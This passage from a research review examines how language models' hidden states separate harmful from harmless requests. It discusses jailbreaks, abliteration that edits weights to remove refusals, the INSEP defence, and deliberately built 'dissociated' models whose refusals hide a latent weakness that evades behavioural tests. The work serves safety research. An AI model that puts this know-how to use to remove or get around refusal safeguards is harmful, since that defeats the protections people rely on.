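$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big[\cos(h_l,\mu_l^{H})-\cos(h_l,\mu_l^{S})\big].$$

A positive harmfulness score means that the request lies closer to the harmful average. Some jailbreaks with adversarial suffixes or role-play templates lowered the equivalent score for refusal but left the harmfulness score high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too. A defence that acts on recognised harm could therefore catch those suffix and role-play jailbreaks but miss some that use persuasive rewording.

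Claims that jailbreaks have hidden states similar to those of safe requests may depend on which tokens the states come from. Many studies use the last formatting token, where a successful jailbreak may resemble a harmless request simply because the model is about to answer both. GRACE averages hidden states over the tokens of answers, so this explanation doesn't apply to it directly.

Like Lee and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning removed refusals but left recognition largely intact. After fine-tuning on 50 to 400 examples, their models accepted new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score hardly changed. A detector with a fixed threshold of zero would still have flagged these requests, whereas Lee and colleagues' thresholds often failed. Token position is probably not the main reason for this difference, since Zhao and colleagues saw similar stability in the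 refusal states. They also scored the states differently and fine-tuned on answers the model itself had produced under steering, which may have changed the model less.

### From recognition to refusal

Some part of the network must turn recognition into a refusal. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) searches for that part among the attention heads, the components of each layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, using harmful requests and questions that are politically sensitive in China.

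Models that represent a topic equally clearly can respond to it very differently. In a companion study, a linear probe identified politically sensitive questions with 93.8 to 99.0% accuracy in each of four models. Yet Qwen2.5-7B answered accurately in 3% of cases and with propaganda in 94%, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%.

Probe accuracy also needs a control. Frank found that a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels could reach 100% accuracy too. When he trained probes on all but one political category and tested them on the one left out, those trained on the real labels kept 91 to 100% accuracy, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

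In Qwen3-8B, the signal that a question was sensitive formed at layers 15 and 16. A head at layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, then passed it to later heads that strengthened it towards a refusal. The gate contributed less than 1% of the model's direct push towards refusing, so a ranking of heads by their direct effect on the output missed it. But switching it off weakened five of the six later heads he tested. He found a similar sequence in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B.

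The effect on the model's answers was less clear. People judged whether Phi-4-mini refused 33 harmful requests. It refused all 33 when unaltered, 32 with the gate altered, and 8 when Frank altered ten heads in several layers. Refusal in this model therefore depends on a group of heads, and a measurable change inside the network may not change the answer.

The detection signal can also fail to reach the gate. When requests were written in a substitution cipher, the signal fell by 66% in Qwen3, 70% in Gemma and 88% in Phi. In Phi, a stronger signal appeared at deeper layers, after the gate had run. Measuring separation on plain text does not reveal this failure.

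### Less separation, better protection

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made models more resistant to one kind of tampering by reducing separation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if separation made models safe. In this tampering, called abliteration, someone who has downloaded a model edits its weights to remove its refusal direction. The attacker finds that direction from the difference between the model's hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, so INSEP trains the model to make this difference small.

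Let $p$ be the coordinate of a prompt's last hidden state along the refusal direction, with $U$ for harmful and $S$ for harmless prompts. The separation at one layer is

$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p]-\mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p]+\mathrm{Var}_S[p]}.$$

If the averages are 8 and 2 and the variances are 2 and 1, $d$ is 36/3 = 12. If training moves the averages to 5 and 4 without changing the variances, $d$ falls to 1/3. Shrinking every hidden state by the same factor would leave $d$ unchanged.

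Making all prompts look alike could also destroy the refusals. INSEP therefore combines the separation term with three ordinary losses on the output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d\frac{d}{d_0} + \lambda_r\mathcal{R} + \lambda_c\mathcal{C} + \lambda_p\mathcal{P}.$$

$d_0$ is the separation before training. $\mathcal{R}$ trains the model to keep its refusals, $\mathcal{C}$ to keep its answers to harmless prompts, and $\mathcal{P}$ to refuse even after a compliant opening. At each step, the algorithm updates only an adapter, using the harmful and harmless prompts that are currently easiest to separate.

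The team compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models, using four versions of abliteration and a prefilling attack. Their overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines low harm with useful, coherent answers and retained knowledge. INSEP averaged 0.799, circuit breakers 0.563 and the undefended models 0.469. On Qwen2.5-7B, circuit breakers did no better than no defence, but the default settings had apparently hardly changed the model. A search for better settings raised the circuit breakers' score from 0.459 to 0.763.

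The team also retrained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the loss removed. The table gives average harm scores on a scale from 0 to 1, including the undefended model's.

| Training | Standard abliteration | Automated abliteration (Heretic) | Prefilled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.101 |
| Full INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.022 |
| Without the separation term | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.010 |
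| Without the prefilling term | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.062 |

With the same training length and output losses, adding the hidden-state term made the model much more resistant to abliteration, although the output losses also provided much of the protection. The model resisted prefilling, the only attack tested that doesn't change the weights, at least as well without the hidden-state term.

INSEP leaves harmful prompts distinguishable from harmless ones. On Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC along the refusal direction fell from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance, but along another direction it stayed at 0.999. Brugere and colleagues tested whether that second direction also controlled refusal. Removing it from the undefended model raised harm from 0.08 to 0.40, while removing the ordinary refusal direction raised it to 0.54. The second direction therefore had less influence on the answers, even though it separated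 the prompts better. It already separated them at the model's first layer, which suggests that it reflects what the prompts are about.

INSEP's aim is compatible in principle with that of GRACE or the triplet loss, because a model could separate harmful from harmless text along some directions but not along the one that abliteration removes. However, a single distance between the two groups cannot show which of these directions affects behaviour.

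The protection is also narrow. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the INSEP version of Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended version. An attacker who also searched over token positions raised the worst-case harm to 0.328. Training on five positions reduced it to 0.133. The experiments included neither attackers who re-optimise their direction against the defended model nor jailbreak prompts such as GCG or PAIR.

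### Equal refusals and unequal vulnerability

Hidden states can still be informative. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built what they call "dissociated" models, whose weakness appears only when someone disturbs their hidden states. They trained versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B to refuse as the originals do, but to comply when a small fixed vector is added at one middle layer.

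To compare them with the originals, the team defined a Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS). A search finds a small disturbance $\delta$ of the hidden states that pushes the model towards compliance. With $S$ for the harmlessness of the answer before the disturbance and $S'$ for its harmlessness afterwards,

$$\mathrm{LVS} = \frac{\max(0,\,S-S')}{\log(1+\|\delta\|_2)+10^{-4}}.$$

If harmlessness falls from 2.0 to 0.5 under a disturbance of length 3, the LVS is 1.5/1.39, or about 1.08. If the same fall takes a disturbance of length 20, the score is about 0.49. A model that already gives harmful answers also scores near zero, because its harmlessness cannot fall further, so the LVS is meaningful only alongside ordinary tests.

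| Measure | Gemma: original | Dissociated | Llama: original | Dissociated | Qwen: original | Dissociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests answered (%) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| Gap between unsafe and safe answers on a fixed probe | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| LVS at the targeted layer | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Success of a hidden-state attack (%) | 3 | 54 | 9 | 86 | 48 | 82 |

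The dissociated models look at least as safe as the originals when judged by their refusals. The fixed probe doesn't distinguish them either, because both sets of models separate refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly. They differ in how they respond to the disturbances. Random disturbances of the same size succeeded at most 12% of the time, so the dissociated models are not fragile in every direction.

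An attacker could exploit some of this weakness with text alone. On Llama, GCG succeeded on 52% of 25 requests against the dissociated model and 16% against the original. Ready-made jailbreak prompts did not reveal the weakness consistently. Compared with the original models, they worked better on the dissociated Llama but worse on the dissociated Gemma.

The result is stronger evidence against this probe than against probes in general. The probe used the average hidden state of the answer, while the training had changed the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A probe at that token might have detected the difference, although the researchers needed a harmfully fine-tuned copy of the model to identify the relevant direction in the hidden states.

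Jiang and colleagues present the models as proof that such a gap can exist, but do not claim that ordinary training produces it. They ran the same tests on four released safety-trained models and found no large gap. The circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B barely responded to any of the disturbances. This result favours circuit breakers, though Schwinn and Geisler's stronger attack bypassed them.

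### What a causal test would need

Most geometric measures in this literature are correlational. For example, AVQI (from GRACE) and MMDR (from Simko and colleagues) describe where hidden states lie or how far they moved, but neither involves changing the states to see what happens to the answers.

To test whether separation causes safer behaviour, one could train copies of the same model that differ only in the weight on the separation loss, with the same data, adapters, training length and output losses. Trying several loss weights would show whether attack success falls steadily as separation grows. INSEP's experiment with and without its separation term follows this design, but its loss has the opposite aim and it addresses a different threat.

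Another group of models should serve as a control, with hidden states that move just as far but don't separate harmful from harmless text. Without this control, the benefit might come from disturbing the harmful states, as circuit breakers do, rather than from separating them. Researchers would also have to measure the separation on unseen harmful and harmless prompts matched in topic and format, and compare the result with a word-frequency classifier's.

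Researchers should then run the test in reverse, moving a trained model's harmful states back along the separating direction while the model runs and leaving everything else in those states unchanged. If the protection disappears, the model was relying on the separation. Lee and colleagues replaced whole hidden states, which can't establish this because it restores everything in the state at once. For comparison, researchers could move the states the same distance in random directions, as Jiang and colleagues did.

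The test must measure the text the model writes, including its answers to harmless requests, because Frank's gate had clear effects inside the model but hardly any on its refusals. It must also include attackers who know the defence, because attacks can be optimised to get past latent defences while still producing harmful answers.

In the closest existing experiment on jailbreaks, Simko and colleagues removed the separation term from their triplet loss. The experiment was too small to show whether the separation had any effect. A larger run of the same comparison would be a reasonable place to start, since it would take little compute.
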